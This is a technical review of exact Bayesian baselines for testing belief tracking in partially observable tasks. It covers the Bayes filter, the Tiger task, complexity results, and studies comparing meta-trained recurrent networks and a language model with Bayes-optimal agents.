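# Exact Bayesian baselines for evaluating belief tracking in sequential decision tasks

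## What an exact Bayesian baseline is and what it takes to compute one

An agent in a partially observable environment cannot see everything that affects the outcome of its actions. A robot in an office building may not know which floor it is on, and a gambler does not know how often a slot machine pays. The agent has to infer what it cannot see from its past observations and actions, then act on that inference, which may be wrong. Bayes' rule gives the correct inference by using the evidence to update the prior probability of each possibility to a posterior probability. The full calculation is infeasible for most environments of practical interest, but a computer can do it for some small ones. The result is an exact baseline, a standard for testing whether a neural network trained on reward or text arrives at the same probabilities, or at least acts as if it had.

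The usual mathematical framework is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Karl Johan Åström described it in 1965 and operations researchers worked out the early solution methods. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, then set those methods out for researchers in artificial intelligence. A POMDP consists of the following parts:

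- a set S of hidden states, one of which is the true state of the environment at each step;
- a set A of actions;
- a transition model T(s′ | s, a), the probability that the environment moves to state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s;
- a set Ω of observations, with an observation model O(o | s′, a), the probability that the agent observes o when its action a has led to state s′;
- a reward R(s, a) for taking action a in state s;
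- a starting distribution over the hidden states, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

The experimenter knows all of this, but the agent sees only its own actions, the observations and the rewards. The record of these up to the present step is the agent's history. The agent aims to maximize the expected return, where the return is the discounted sum of rewards.

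### The belief and how to update it

The belief b(s) is the probability that the environment is in hidden state s, given the history. It starts as the starting distribution. After each action a and observation o, a procedure known as the Bayes filter computes the new belief b′ from the old one in two steps. It first predicts where the environment has gone, without regard to the new observation:

p(s′) = Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) · b(s)

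The sum runs over every state s in which the environment might have been, and p(s′) is the predicted probability that it is now in s′. The filter then corrects the prediction by the likelihood of the observation:

b′(s′) = O(o | s′, a) · p(s′) / P(o | b, a)

The denominator P(o | b, a) is the sum of the numerator over all states. It is the probability of seeing o after taking action a with belief b, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1. If the rewards carry information about the hidden state, the experimenter has to include them in the observation, because the filter has no separate input for rewards.

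Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the update with four squares in a row. The third square is the goal and looks different from the other three, which look alike. A move east or west succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way, and an agent that runs into the end of the row stays where it is. Suppose the agent is equally likely to be on any of the three ordinary squares, moves east and does not see the goal. The prediction step gives the four squares probabilities of 0.067, 0.300, 0.333 and 0.300. The correction step sets the third probability to zero and rescales the others, which gives 0.100, 0.450, 0 and 0.450. After the agent moves east again and still does not see the goal, the belief is 0.100, 0.164, 0 and 0.736, so the agent is now fairly sure that it is at the eastern end, even though it has seen only squares that look alike.

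An exact baseline is correct only if its model and code are correct, and it is easy to leave out a step. *Belief-State Engine* (Chattopadhayay and Halder, 2026) attaches a Bayes filter to a language model and reports that the algorithm in an earlier version of the paper had no prediction step, so it gave a wrong posterior wherever actions can change the hidden state. In the row of four squares, a filter with only the correction step would keep the belief at one third for each ordinary square, however often the agent moved east.

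The belief matters because it is a sufficient statistic. An agent that has it can discard the rest of the history without losing anything. The future depends on the past only through the present state of the environment, and the belief contains everything the history reveals about that state. Two histories that lead to the same belief therefore give the same probabilities for every future observation and reward, whatever the agent goes on to do, and the same plan is best after both. The most probable state alone is not enough, because it leaves out how certain the agent is. An agent that is 51% sure and one that is 99% sure may have the same best guess, but the less certain one may do better to gather more evidence.

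Chattopadhayay and Halder also prove a converse. One can compute the belief from any summary of the history that the agent can update step by step and that fixes the probabilities of the hidden states and of the next observation. The belief is therefore minimal as well as sufficient, in the sense that no coarser summary supports the same predictions. An agent that only has to choose actions may need less information than the belief contains.

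### The Tiger task

The Tiger task is a standard example with only two hidden states. An agent faces two closed doors, one with a tiger behind it and the other with a treasure. The tiger is equally likely to be behind either door. Opening the treasure door gives a reward of 10, and opening the tiger door gives a reward of -100. The agent can also listen, which gives a reward of -1 and lets it hear a growl from the tiger's side with probability 0.85. Once the agent opens a door, the task restarts with the tiger behind a random door. Kaelbling and colleagues work through this task at length, but documentation on R-universe, a repository of R packages, credits it to a 1994 paper by the same three researchers.

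Let b be the belief that the tiger is on the left, so that b starts at 0.50. Listening does not move the tiger, so the prediction step changes nothing and only the correction step has work to do. After one growl on the left,

b′ = (0.85 × 0.50) / (0.85 × 0.50 + 0.15 × 0.50) = 0.85.

After a further growl on the left,

b′ = (0.85 × 0.85) / (0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15) ≈ 0.97.

Opening the right-hand door gives a reward of 10 with probability b and −100 with probability 1 − b, so its expected reward is 110b − 100.

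| Growls on the left minus growls on the right | Belief that the tiger is on the left | Expected reward for opening the right-hand door |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | −45.0 |
| 1 | 0.850 | −6.5 |
| 2 | 0.970 | +6.7 |
| 3 | 0.995 | +9.4 |

After one growl, the agent is 85% sure which door hides the tiger, but opening the other door is still a bad bet because the penalty for finding the tiger is ten times the reward for finding the treasure. Based on immediate reward alone, opening is better than listening, which has a reward of −1, only when the agent's belief exceeds 0.90.

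The table also illustrates sufficiency. A left growl, a right growl and another left growl produce the same belief as a single left growl. Ten growls can come in 1,024 sequences, which lead to only 11 different beliefs.

Chattopadhayay and Halder ran the task with GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 language model. In their version, the agent hears one growl before its first decision. Given only the latest observation, the model opened a door at once in all 40 episodes. It did the same when it kept a running account of its beliefs in its own words. Each version found the treasure 32 times, for a mean return of −12.00 (32 successes at 10 and 8 failures at −100). When the model received the exact belief as a pair of numbers in place of the history, it listened 1.45 times on average, succeeded in 38 episodes and had a mean return of 3.06.

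The difference is in the direction the arithmetic predicts, but its size is uncertain. A single encounter with the tiger cancels out ten treasures, and the 95% interval around 3.06 runs from −4.41 to 8.24. This interval includes zero, although Chattopadhayay and Halder say it does not. In another set of 25 episodes, the same arrangement succeeded only 21 times, with a mean return of −9.23. Their abstract lists six comparison agents, but they ran only the two described here because of cost.

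Tiger cannot expose a missing prediction step. Listening leaves the tiger where it is, so a filter without that step still gives correct beliefs until the agent opens a door. When Chattopadhayay and Halder removed the step in the same 25-episode runs, the agent did no worse, succeeding in 23 episodes. When they removed the correction step, the belief stayed at 0.50 and 23 of the 25 episodes ran out of time with the agent still listening.

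### Knowing the belief and knowing what to do

The term "exact baseline" can refer to the exact belief or to the Bayes-optimal policy, which is the rule for acting on beliefs that gives the highest expected return. The two differ greatly in how hard they are to compute.

The exact belief is cheap. The prediction step multiplies and adds once for every pair of an old state and a new one, so its cost grows with the square of the number of hidden states: four products for Tiger, about a million for a task with 1,000 states. The correction step adds one product per state, and the filter has to store only one probability per state between steps. Nor does the filter need to know why the agent acted as it did. An experimenter can run it beside a well-trained agent, a badly trained one or one that acts at random, and it will give the right belief for each. (Where the hidden state is continuous the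 sums become integrals, and researchers often fall back on a particle filter, which approximates the belief by a cloud of sampled states.)

The Bayes-optimal policy needs much more, because the value of an action depends on what the agent may learn from it and on what it would do with the knowledge. The standard approach treats the belief itself as the state of a new decision process, the belief MDP, which hides nothing from the agent. If V(b) is the best return that an agent can expect from belief b onwards, then

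V(b) = maxₐ [ Σₛ b(s) · R(s, a) + γ · Σₒ P(o | b, a) · V(b′) ],

where b′ is the belief that the filter produces from b, a and o. This is the Bellman equation. The part before the plus sign is the expected immediate reward, and the part after it is the expected value of the beliefs to which the action may lead. Listening for the tiger has no special status here. It brings in −1 at once and pays for itself through the rest of the formula, by leading to beliefs from which the agent can act well.

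The filter uses the true model of the environment, so its beliefs match the real frequencies. The formula therefore doesn't reward an agent merely for thinking that it is in a good state, although, as Kaelbling and colleagues remark, it seems to. A policy is likewise Bayes-optimal only for a particular prior and model, and an agent that learned under different ones may perform worse than that policy even if it reasons correctly.

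There are infinitely many beliefs, even with two hidden states, so value iteration stores plans instead of a value for each belief. It builds these plans backwards from the last step. With one step left, a plan is a single action. With more steps left, it is a tree, made up of an action followed by one shorter plan for each possible observation. The expected return of a fixed plan is an average over the hidden states, weighted by the belief. With two states, this return is a straight line when plotted against the belief (with more states, it is a plane or its equivalent). The value function is the upper edge of all these lines. It is convex, high near certainty and lower in the middle, where the agent does not know enough to choose well. Value iteration can discard any plan whose line never reaches the upper edge.

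In Tiger there are three plans for the last step. Listening gives a flat line at −1, opening the right-hand door gives the line 110b − 100, and opening the left-hand door gives 10 − 110b. The door lines cross the listening line at beliefs of 0.90 and 0.10, so an agent with one step left should listen between those values and open a door outside them. For two steps there are 3 × 3² = 27 candidate plans, since each of the three first actions can be followed by any of three last actions after each of the two growls. Only five of these plans are best at any belief, and all five begin with listening. If the agent opens a door with two steps left, the tiger is placed again at random and the agent can do no better than listen on the last step, so it may as well listen first and open a door afterwards. The optimal plans for three steps also begin with listening at every belief. With four or more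 steps left, opening a door immediately is again the best choice at some beliefs.

Discarding plans at every stage makes the method workable. The number of candidates at each stage is |A| × N^|Ω|, where |A| is the number of actions, |Ω| the number of observations and N the number of plans kept from the previous stage. If none were discarded, Tiger would already have more than 14 million plans for four steps. Kaelbling and colleagues describe the witness algorithm, which avoids listing all the candidates, but they report that even this becomes impractical beyond about 15 states and 15 observations. Faster machines and later algorithms have raised that limit since 1998, but by much less than one might hope given how little computation the filter needs.

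For long horizons, the optimal policy in Tiger is to listen until growls from one side outnumber those from the other by two, then open the opposite door. An agent can follow this rule with a counter that runs from −2 to 2, without using any probabilities. Similar shortcuts exist in many other tasks, because the optimal policy divides the possible beliefs into regions, and the same plan is optimal for every belief within a region. An agent that tracks only the region can act optimally without knowing the exact probability. Optimal behaviour is therefore weak evidence that an agent represents the belief.

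Another weakness of Tiger as a test is that an agent can match the optimal policy without planning ahead. An agent that opens a door as soon as its belief passes 0.90 will listen at 0.50 and 0.85 and open at 0.97, which is exactly the long-run optimal policy when starting from an even belief. Lowering the accuracy of listening to 65% separates the two policies. A lead of four growls then brings the belief to about 0.92, and the short-sighted agent opens the door, but Kaelbling and colleagues find that the optimal policy is to wait for a lead of five.

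The optimal policy also depends on what happens after a door is opened. If the first door ends the episode and there is no discounting, an agent with a belief of 0.97 can expect 6.7 from opening immediately, or at least 7.6 from listening again before deciding, after subtracting the listening penalty. It should therefore wait for a third growl. In the version that starts afresh after each door, it should open after two, because waiting for a third also delays the next treasure. The rewards and the exact belief at every step are the same in both versions. A policy that is Bayes-optimal in one version of a task may therefore not be optimal in another, even when the exact belief is unchanged.

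### What the complexity results rule out

The difficulty of computing optimal policies lies in the problem itself rather than in the algorithms. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987) proved in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* that finding an optimal policy is PSPACE-complete when the agent only partially observes the state. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the problem, however long the computation takes. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in this class, and hardly anyone expects a polynomial-time method for them. When the agent observes the full state, an optimal policy can be found in polynomial time.

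The result applies to tasks with a finite number of steps and assumes that the policy may take any form, however long it is to write down. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* makes this assumption explicit and shows that finding the best policy of restricted size falls into a different complexity class, which is contained in PSPACE. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis also proved that even unlimited computation in advance would most likely not yield an optimal policy that an agent could then apply quickly and with modest memory. In general, therefore, an exact baseline cannot be computed once in advance and then simply looked up.

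The question of whether a good enough policy exists is undecidable for tasks without a last step. Madani, Hanks and Condon (2003) proved in *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* that no algorithm can take an arbitrary POMDP and an arbitrary threshold and always answer correctly whether some policy reaches the threshold. This holds for both discounted and undiscounted total reward.

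Experimenters can still report a Bayes-optimal return for a discounted task with no last step, because discounting makes the distant future negligible. With γ = 0.95 and rewards no larger than 100 in absolute value, everything after the 300th step changes the return by less than 0.001. They can therefore solve a long but finite version and know how far off the answer can be. However, no algorithm can decide in every case whether the optimal value is above or below a given threshold, because the value may lie exactly on it. For these tasks, then, "exact" usually means exact up to an error that the experimenter chooses and can make as small as needed. This qualification hardly matters in Tiger, where Kaelbling and colleagues found that the shape of the optimal plan stopped changing at a horizon of 56 steps and was still the same at 105.

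These are all worst-case results, so tasks that are small or have a convenient structure may still be tractable. For example, some bandit problems can be solved with Gittins indices, which score each option separately and so avoid planning over all the options together.

### Recurrent networks and meta-reinforcement learning

A neural agent receives neither the model nor the belief. The usual design for a partially observable task is a recurrent network, which carries a list of numbers, the network state, from one time step to the next. Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, point out that the network state and the belief change by rules of the same form. If z is the network state and b the belief, then

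zₜ = u(zₜ₋₁; aₜ₋₁, oₜ) and bₜ = f(bₜ₋₁; aₜ₋₁, oₜ).

In both cases the new value depends only on the old value, the last action and the new observation. The function f is the Bayes filter, which follows from the model of the environment. The function u depends on the network's weights, which training adjusts. If training brought u close to f, or to f expressed in different coordinates, the network would encode the belief.

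In Tiger, a single unit that keeps a running sum can hold the whole belief. The sum is the logarithm of the odds that the tiger is on the left. It starts at 0 and returns to 0 when a door opens. Each growl on the left adds ln(0.85/0.15), or about 1.73, and each growl on the right subtracts the same amount. The logistic function, a standard component of neural networks, converts the sum back into a probability, which is 0.85 after one growl on the left (1.73) and 0.97 after two (3.47). Addition alone is not enough in tasks where the hidden state changes on its own, because the prediction step then mixes probabilities together.

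A network that could represent the belief may not learn to do so, because training rewards the network for its outputs, and many different network states support the same outputs. The network may keep details of the history that no longer matter and drop distinctions between beliefs that call for the same action.

Many experiments with exact baselines use meta-reinforcement learning, which trains a single agent on many tasks drawn from a distribution so that it learns to adapt within each new task. The best-known agent of this type is RL². *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation Under Partial Observability* (Kuo, Dabney and colleagues, 2025) describes RL² as a recurrent network that learns both its memory and its policy from reward alone. After training, the weights stay fixed, and the agent adapts to a new task through changes in the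 network's state.

Meta-reinforcement learning is a POMDP because the agent does not see which task it has, even if it sees everything within that task. The task is the hidden state, or the hidden part of the state, and the distribution of training tasks is the prior. In a two-armed bandit, for example, each arm may pay out with a fixed probability that the experimenter draws at random at the start of the episode. The hidden state is the pair of probabilities, and the payouts are the only evidence about them. Because the task stays the same throughout the episode, the prediction step leaves the belief unchanged, as it does when the agent in Tiger listens.

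This view also explains why a Bayesian standard is fair to an agent that was never taught probability theory. Training pushes up the average return over tasks drawn from the distribution. The policy with the highest possible average return is, by definition, the Bayes-optimal policy with that distribution as its prior, so a fully successful training run would have to match its return. Experiments must determine whether actual runs come close, and Kuo and colleagues note that agents trained on reward alone can struggle when they must first work to find out which task they face.

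An experimenter can compare an agent with an exact baseline in four ways. The first two are to compare its return over many episodes with that of the Bayes-optimal policy, and to check whether it chooses the same actions as that policy given the same history. The third is to compare its network state with the exact belief, which is harder because the numbers in the state have no fixed meaning. Researchers fit a decoder that predicts the belief from the network state, estimate how much information the two share, or use state machine simulation, which tests whether the network and the Bayesian solution can imitate each other step by step. The fourth is to check a language model's stated belief, meaning what it writes about which possibilities remain open, directly against the posterior. The first two comparisons need the Bayes-optimal policy, but the last two need only the exact belief. Experimenters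 can therefore test whether an agent has drawn the right conclusions from what it has seen even when a task is far too large to compute an optimal policy, provided they can still compute the exact belief.

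## Coin flips and two-armed bandits: do trained networks compute what Bayes' rule computes?

The DeepMind report *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang et al., 2019) argued that a fully trained network with memory must match the Bayes-optimal policy, and also made a claim about how such networks work internally. *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang et al., 2020) tested both claims on tasks simple enough to have known solutions.

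Suppose an experimenter draws a coin's bias from a prior and flips the coin 20 times. Before each flip, a network predicts the probability of heads from the earlier flips, without being given the bias. Its loss on each flip is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the side that came up. For any history of flips, the expected loss is lowest when the network outputs the true probability of heads given that history. This probability is the Bayesian forecast, which is the average of all possible biases, each weighted by its posterior probability.

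Training lowers the average loss over a large random sample of coins. This average approximates the expected loss, which the Bayesian forecast minimizes. A network that reached the minimum would give Bayesian forecasts even though nobody had programmed Bayes' rule into it. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) calls this amortized Bayesian inference, because the network does the heavy computation once, during training, and then needs little computation for each forecast.

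A stronger claim is that the network's memory becomes a state machine that tracks the task's sufficient statistics, much as a Bayesian program would. Good forecasts alone cannot establish this, so Mikulik and colleagues compared the outputs and internal states of trained networks with those of Bayesian agents.

### Fourteen tasks with known answers

The experiments used ten prediction tasks and four two-armed bandits, all with episodes of 20 steps. The prediction tasks are coin flips with three different priors over the bias, draws from three categories with three priors over their probabilities, exponentially distributed values with two priors over the rate, and normally distributed values with two priors over the mean. Two of the bandits have payoffs of 1 or 0, and the other two have normally distributed payoffs.

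In every task the prior is conjugate, which means that the belief keeps the same mathematical form as the prior and Bayes' rule only has to update a few numbers. For a coin with bias θ, a history of s heads and f tails has likelihood θˢ(1 − θ)ᶠ, whatever the order of the flips. If the prior is Beta(1,1), which makes all biases equally likely, the belief is

If the prior on a coin's probability of heads is uniform, the posterior after s heads and f tails is Beta(1 + s, 1 + f), and the probability of heads on the next flip is (1 + s) / (2 + s + f).

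After two heads and one tail, this probability is 3/5, or 0.60. Under the prior Beta(1,5), which favours coins that rarely land heads, the same three flips give (1 + 2) / (6 + 3), or about 0.33. The counts are a sufficient statistic in both cases, but the forecast also depends on the prior, so a network has to learn the prior as well as how to count. An arm that gives a reward of 1 or 0 works like a coin, with successes and failures in place of heads and tails, so four counts are enough to represent the exact belief about two such arms.

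The networks were LSTMs, recurrent networks with gates that control what they keep and forget. Their state had 64 numbers in the prediction tasks and 512 in the bandit tasks, whereas the Bayesian agent needs between two and four. For each task, Mikulik and colleagues trained ten networks from different random starting weights. They trained the prediction networks on log loss for 10 million steps and the bandit networks on reward alone for 100 million.

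### Gittins indices and the 20-step horizon

In the prediction tasks, the exact baseline is a one-line formula. The bandit baseline also needs a policy, because pulling an arm gives information as well as reward. Computing the value of every possible history would be infeasible, because 20 pulls with two arms and two results per pull can produce about 1.1 trillion histories. Mikulik and colleagues used Gittins indices instead.

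A Gittins index is a score for a single arm, computed from the belief about that arm alone. If an agent pulls only that arm and may stop at any time, the index is the highest ratio of expected discounted reward to expected discounted number of pulls that any stopping rule can achieve. The policy is to pull the arm with the highest index.

In the experiments, an untried arm pays 1 or 0, all success rates are equally likely, and the discount factor is 0.95. The arm's expected payoff is 0.50, but its index is at least 0.72, because the rule "pull until the first failure" already achieves that ratio. The index exceeds the expected payoff because the agent can keep a good arm and drop a bad one. An arm known to pay 60% of the time has an index of exactly 0.60, so the untried arm is the better choice even though its expected payoff is lower.

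This policy is optimal for independent arms when the pulls continue forever with constant discounting, but the episodes here end after 20 pulls. The paper's appendix first gives a recursion that correctly sets the value to zero at the end of the episode, then replaces the recursion's values with Gittins indices without discussing the difference. The difference isn't negligible in principle, because with a discount factor of 0.95, pulls after the twentieth carry 36% of the total weight in an endless task.

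The error arises near the end of an episode, when an index agent still gives up reward for information it has no time to use. In the example with the 60% arm, trying the unknown arm is worthwhile if at least four pulls remain. With three or fewer, it loses reward on average, up to 0.10 on the last pull. The index agent tries the arm regardless, so a well-trained network could beat it slightly. Very small differences in return are therefore hard to interpret, but the broad comparison still holds.

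For the two bandits with 1-or-0 payoffs, the approximation was also unnecessary. Many histories lead to the same counts, so the four counts can take only 8,855 combinations across all 20 decisions. A computer can work backwards through them almost instantly to obtain the exact 20-step policy. The bandits with normal payoffs are harder because beliefs about them vary continuously.

### How closely the outputs match

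On the prediction tasks, the measure of behaviour is a network's extra log loss relative to the Bayesian forecast, summed over the episode. For the coin with the uniform prior, the median was 3.178 before training and 0.006 after it. Over 20 flips, the Bayesian forecaster has an expected loss of about 11.15, and a forecaster that always predicts 50% has a loss of 13.86. The untrained networks were therefore slightly worse than constant guessing, and the trained ones came within about 0.05% of the lowest possible loss. Across all ten prediction tasks, the median extra loss after training was between 0.001 and 0.066.

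For the bandit tasks, Mikulik and colleagues compared rewards instead of action probabilities, because a bandit can have several optimal policies. The median difference from the Bayesian agent fell from 0.109 to 0.005 on the bandit with uniform priors, and from 0.415 to 0.010 on the one with the most variable normal payoffs. Their formula adds up rewards over the episode, but figures this small only make sense as averages per pull. A difference of 0.005 per pull is one success every ten episodes. The formula takes the absolute value, so it does not show whether the network or the Bayesian agent earned more.

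The ten training runs on each task behaved differently at first, then converged on the Bayesian solution. The networks also stayed close to it when episodes ran to 30 steps, ten more than in training. The prediction by Ortega and colleagues held for the networks' outputs on all 14 tasks.

### Can each agent simulate the other?

Mikulik and colleagues borrowed the concept of simulation from theoretical computer science to compare the internal computations. A trained network and a Bayesian program are both state machines, because each combines its current state with an input to produce an output and a new state. Machine M simulates machine N if each of N's states can be mapped to a state of M so that, given the same inputs, M passes through the corresponding states and gives the same outputs. The two machines are computationally equivalent if each simulates the other.

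Networks have continuous states and rarely match anything exactly, so the experiment used an approximate version:

1. Both agents receive the same history. On the bandits, the trained network chooses the arms, and the Bayesian agent updates on the resulting actions and rewards.
2. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most, reduces the network state to as many numbers as the Bayesian agent has. Both sets of numbers are then on a common scale, with a variance of 1.
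3. A small feedforward network learns a map from one agent's states to the other's, using 500 episodes.
4. The state dissimilarity is the mean squared error of this map on 500 new episodes. A map that always gave the average state would score about 1.
5. The output dissimilarity comes from placing the mapped state in the second agent and comparing its output with the first agent's.

The whole procedure runs once with a map from the network to the Bayesian agent and once with a map in the other direction. Mikulik and colleagues explain why the direction matters with two short histories, heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads. Both contain two heads and one tail, so the Bayesian agent ends in the same state after either one. A network that has kept some trace of the order may end in two different states. A map from the network to the Bayesian agent can easily send both network states to the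 same counts, but a map in the other direction can send the single Bayesian state to only one network state. At best, that state lies somewhere between the two correct ones, and perhaps the network never enters it and forecasts poorly from it.

Both directions are necessary. A network that stored every flip would have a low state dissimilarity in the first direction, provided the fitted map could count heads and tails. Only the second direction can show that it keeps far more than it needs. If a network's state never changed, that state would be trivial to predict from the counts, and only the first direction would show that the network had learned nothing.

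Mikulik and colleagues report medians over the ten training runs. The table shows seven of the 14 tasks, with the value before training followed by the value after it.

| Task | Network to Bayesian agent: state | Network to Bayesian agent: output | Bayesian agent to network: state | Bayesian agent to network: output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin, prior Beta(1,1) | 0.343 → 0.031 | 0.162 → 0.0006 | 0.209 → 0.015 | 0.152 → 0.030 |
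| Coin, prior Beta(1,5) | 0.445 → 0.023 | 0.419 → 0.0002 | 0.326 → 0.010 | 0.289 → 0.156 |
| Three categories, uniform prior | 0.091 → 0.014 | 0.194 → 0.001 | 0.085 → 0.005 | 0.176 → 0.010 |
| Normal values, low noise | 0.214 → 0.011 | 4.567 → 0.013 | 0.015 → 0.006 | 1.277 → 0.746 |
| Bandit, both arms Beta(1,1) | 0.036 → 0.023 | 0.114 → 0.002 | 0.061 → 0.021 | 0.045 → 0.104 |
| Bandit, arms Beta(2,1) and Beta(1,2) | 0.028 → 0.040 | 0.150 → 0.004 | 0.051 → 0.095 | 0.005 → 0.008 |
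| Bandit, normal payoffs, wide prior | 0.061 → 0.038 | 0.419 → 0.011 | 0.052 → 0.018 | 0.438 → 0.430 |

The Bayesian agent simulates the trained networks well. Given the counts that the map produces from a network's state, it makes nearly the same forecast or earns nearly the same reward as the network.

Translating in the reverse direction, from Bayesian states to network states, works much less well. On the coin with the uniform prior, training removed only about 80% of the output dissimilarity in this direction, compared with more than 99% in the other. With the Beta(1,5) prior, it removed less than half in this direction. On three of the four bandits, a trained network given a translated Bayesian state fell short of the Bayesian agent by roughly as much as an untrained network does. Untrained networks scored about as well or better on this test in all four bandits, so the test shows no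 benefit from training there.

### Why the reverse direction fails

Mikulik and colleagues suspect that the networks' sufficient statistics are not minimal, because training does not force a network to use the same state for heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads.

This is plausible, but the procedure itself could also cause the failure. The map from the Bayesian agent supplies only two to four components of the network state. The experimenters set the rest to their averages, which discards 3% to 12% of the variation in the trained networks' states. If a network's state depended only on the counts but followed a curved surface through its 64 dimensions, a few straight axes would not capture that surface. Replacing the remaining components with averages could then spoil the output even though the representation was minimal. The low state dissimilarities in this direction are consistent with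 this explanation, because they show that the counts predict the leading components of the trained prediction networks very well. A map from the counts to all 64 numbers would help distinguish the two explanations.

### Why untrained networks also do well

A low state dissimilarity does not by itself show that a network has learned Bayes' rule, because untrained networks with random weights also had low dissimilarities on the bandits. On the bandit with Beta(2,1) and Beta(1,2) arms, the Bayesian state was easier to recover from the network before training (dissimilarity 0.028) than after it (0.040).

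Mikulik and colleagues attribute this to a reservoir effect. In a large recurrent network with random weights, different input histories tend to produce different states, so the state holds a scrambled record of the history. The fitted map can recover the counts of successes and failures from this record. A low state dissimilarity therefore shows that the network state contains the information in the belief, but the fitted map may have computed the belief from that information.

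The output test distinguishes trained from untrained networks in this direction, but on the bandits it adds little to the comparison of rewards. If the map recovers the counts accurately, the Bayesian agent makes its usual choice, and the test measures how much the network's reward differs from the Bayesian agent's. Before training, the output dissimilarities on the bandits in the table were 0.114, 0.150 and 0.419, close to the plain differences in reward of 0.109, 0.151 and 0.415. A network that stored its whole history and had a good enough output layer would pass both tests.

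The evidence that the networks compute what Bayes' rule computes is therefore stronger for prediction than for bandits. On the coin tasks, training made the leading components of the network state much easier to predict from the counts, and state dissimilarity fell from 0.209 to 0.015 under the uniform prior. Simply recording the history would not explain this change. On the bandits, the networks behave almost optimally and retain the information the belief requires, but the tests do not show that they condense their histories into anything like the four counts. Kuo and colleagues later applied the same method to POMDPs with richer hidden states.

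### What the referees doubted

NeurIPS published four reviews and a meta-review of *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020). The meta-reviewer recommended acceptance but questioned the significance of the results. They accepted that the comparison needs tasks with known solutions, but thought such tasks were fundamentally different from problems that matter.

One of the NeurIPS referees found the main result unsurprising, because successful training should find the optimal policy if the network can represent it and training rewards it most. The referee was surprised, however, that the bandit networks needed 100 million trials to learn a very simple function. (The appendix gives 100 million training steps, which would be five million episodes if each step is one pull.) The referee also noted that sufficient statistics do not always make decisions easy. In chess, the board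 position contains everything relevant, but choosing a good move still takes lookahead, which these networks could not do.

The submitted abstract said that memory-based meta-learning "is a general technique" for approximating Bayes-optimal agents, even on tasks without tractable models. The final version says it "might serve as" one. The paper also says that its results apply when the network can represent the optimal policy and training converges to it, and either condition may fail on harder tasks. It still says that most of the method scales up well, a claim the same referee had singled out as unsupported.

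A second referee asked why anyone would expect these networks not to be Bayes-optimal on such simple problems, and wanted experiments to distinguish rival hypotheses. This referee suspected that the reverse map might have failed because of spurious patterns in the training data, which would cause errors on unfamiliar tasks. The final paper extends episodes from 20 steps to 30 but does not test the networks on coins or arms drawn from a different prior. Even within the training distribution, 500 test episodes leave out the rarer histories. Under the Beta(1,5) prior, for example, a run of 20 heads has a probability of about 1 in 53,000. The Bayesian forecast after that run is an 81% chance of another head, but a network could give a very different answer with little effect on the averages.

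Another objection concerned the fitted map, which has three layers of 64 or 256 units between input and output. A map that flexible might create a resemblance that the networks themselves lack, so the referee asked for a comparison with agents of limited memory. The final paper includes feedforward networks that see only a fixed number of recent steps. Short windows badly reduced performance. Longer ones restored it almost completely on some tasks, such as those with three categories, but not on others. Mikulik and colleagues report only how well these agents performed and did not apply the simulation test to them, so the comparison does not show whether a flexible map would make an agent with limited memory look Bayesian. The untrained networks are a more direct check, and their low state dissimilarities suggest that the worry was justified for that measure.

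The remaining referee asked how the results depended on letting the trained network generate the test histories. This makes no difference in the prediction tasks, where forecasts don't affect the coin. In a bandit, the agent's choices determine which counts arise. A trained network soon stops pulling an arm that looks bad, so the test histories contain few cases in which an agent has pulled a poor arm many times, and we learn little about what the network would do in those cases. The appendix confirms that the histories always come from the fully trained network, even when the network under test is untrained. The paper names the coverage of possible experiences as the main obstacle to applying the method to more complex agents, but it reports no test with histories from the Bayesian agent. Testing with those histories, or with histories of random pulls, would take little compute because the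 exact belief is just as easy to calculate for either.

### A test without an exact belief

Alver and Precup (2021), in *What Is Going on Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?*, also argue that the network state of a meta-trained agent acts as a belief, but their evidence is much less direct. They used a ten-pull bandit in which one arm always pays 1 and the other never pays. They compared RL² with an agent that had its memory wiped after every pull but was told, from the second pull onwards, which arm was good. Both agents chose at random on the first pull and correctly on the rest, for an average return of 9.5. In a second task, the agent had to find a goal at one end of a corridor and then return to it, and the two agents again performed alike.

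The result shows that RL² retains the information it needs to identify the task, but Alver and Precup neither compute a belief nor examine the network state. Their bandit could hardly reveal a graded belief anyway, because the first pull moves the probability that a given arm is the good one from 0.50 to 0 or 1. An agent that repeats a rewarded choice and otherwise switches arms also averages 9.5, without representing any probabilities.

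## T-mazes and a mountain hike: how much information about the belief a network holds

In the coin and bandit tasks, the hidden state stays fixed throughout an episode. Lambrechts and colleagues trained recurrent networks on mazes and a mountain walk, where the hidden state includes the agent's position and so changes as the agent moves. They estimated how many bits of information the network state carries about the belief and tracked this estimate during training, whereas Mikulik and colleagues had fitted maps between network states and Bayesian states.

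### What the agents have to remember

The T-Maze is a corridor with a junction at the far end. A treasure lies either up or down from the junction, and the agent is shown which only at its starting square. After that, all the corridor squares look alike, and the junction looks the same in both layouts. Finding the treasure gives a reward of 4, while hitting a wall or turning the wrong way gives −0.1. In the shorter maze, the junction is 50 steps from the start. With a discount factor of 0.98, the best possible return is 4 × 0.98⁵⁰, or about 1.46. An agent that reaches the junction just as quickly but has lost the first observation must guess, and averages 0.71. In the longer maze, with a 100-step corridor, the best return is 0.53.

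The hidden state consists of the layout and the position, so the shorter maze has 2 × 51 = 102 possible states. Because every move succeeds, the belief always puts all its probability on the true state. This maze therefore tests memory rather than reasoning under uncertainty. In a stochastic version, the environment replaces the agent's action with a random one 30% of the time. A step to the right succeeds with probability 0.775, and inside the corridor the agent cannot tell whether it has moved. After 20 attempts far from either end, it has advanced 14 squares on average, with a standard deviation of about 2.7. The belief about position spreads out, but the layout remains certain.

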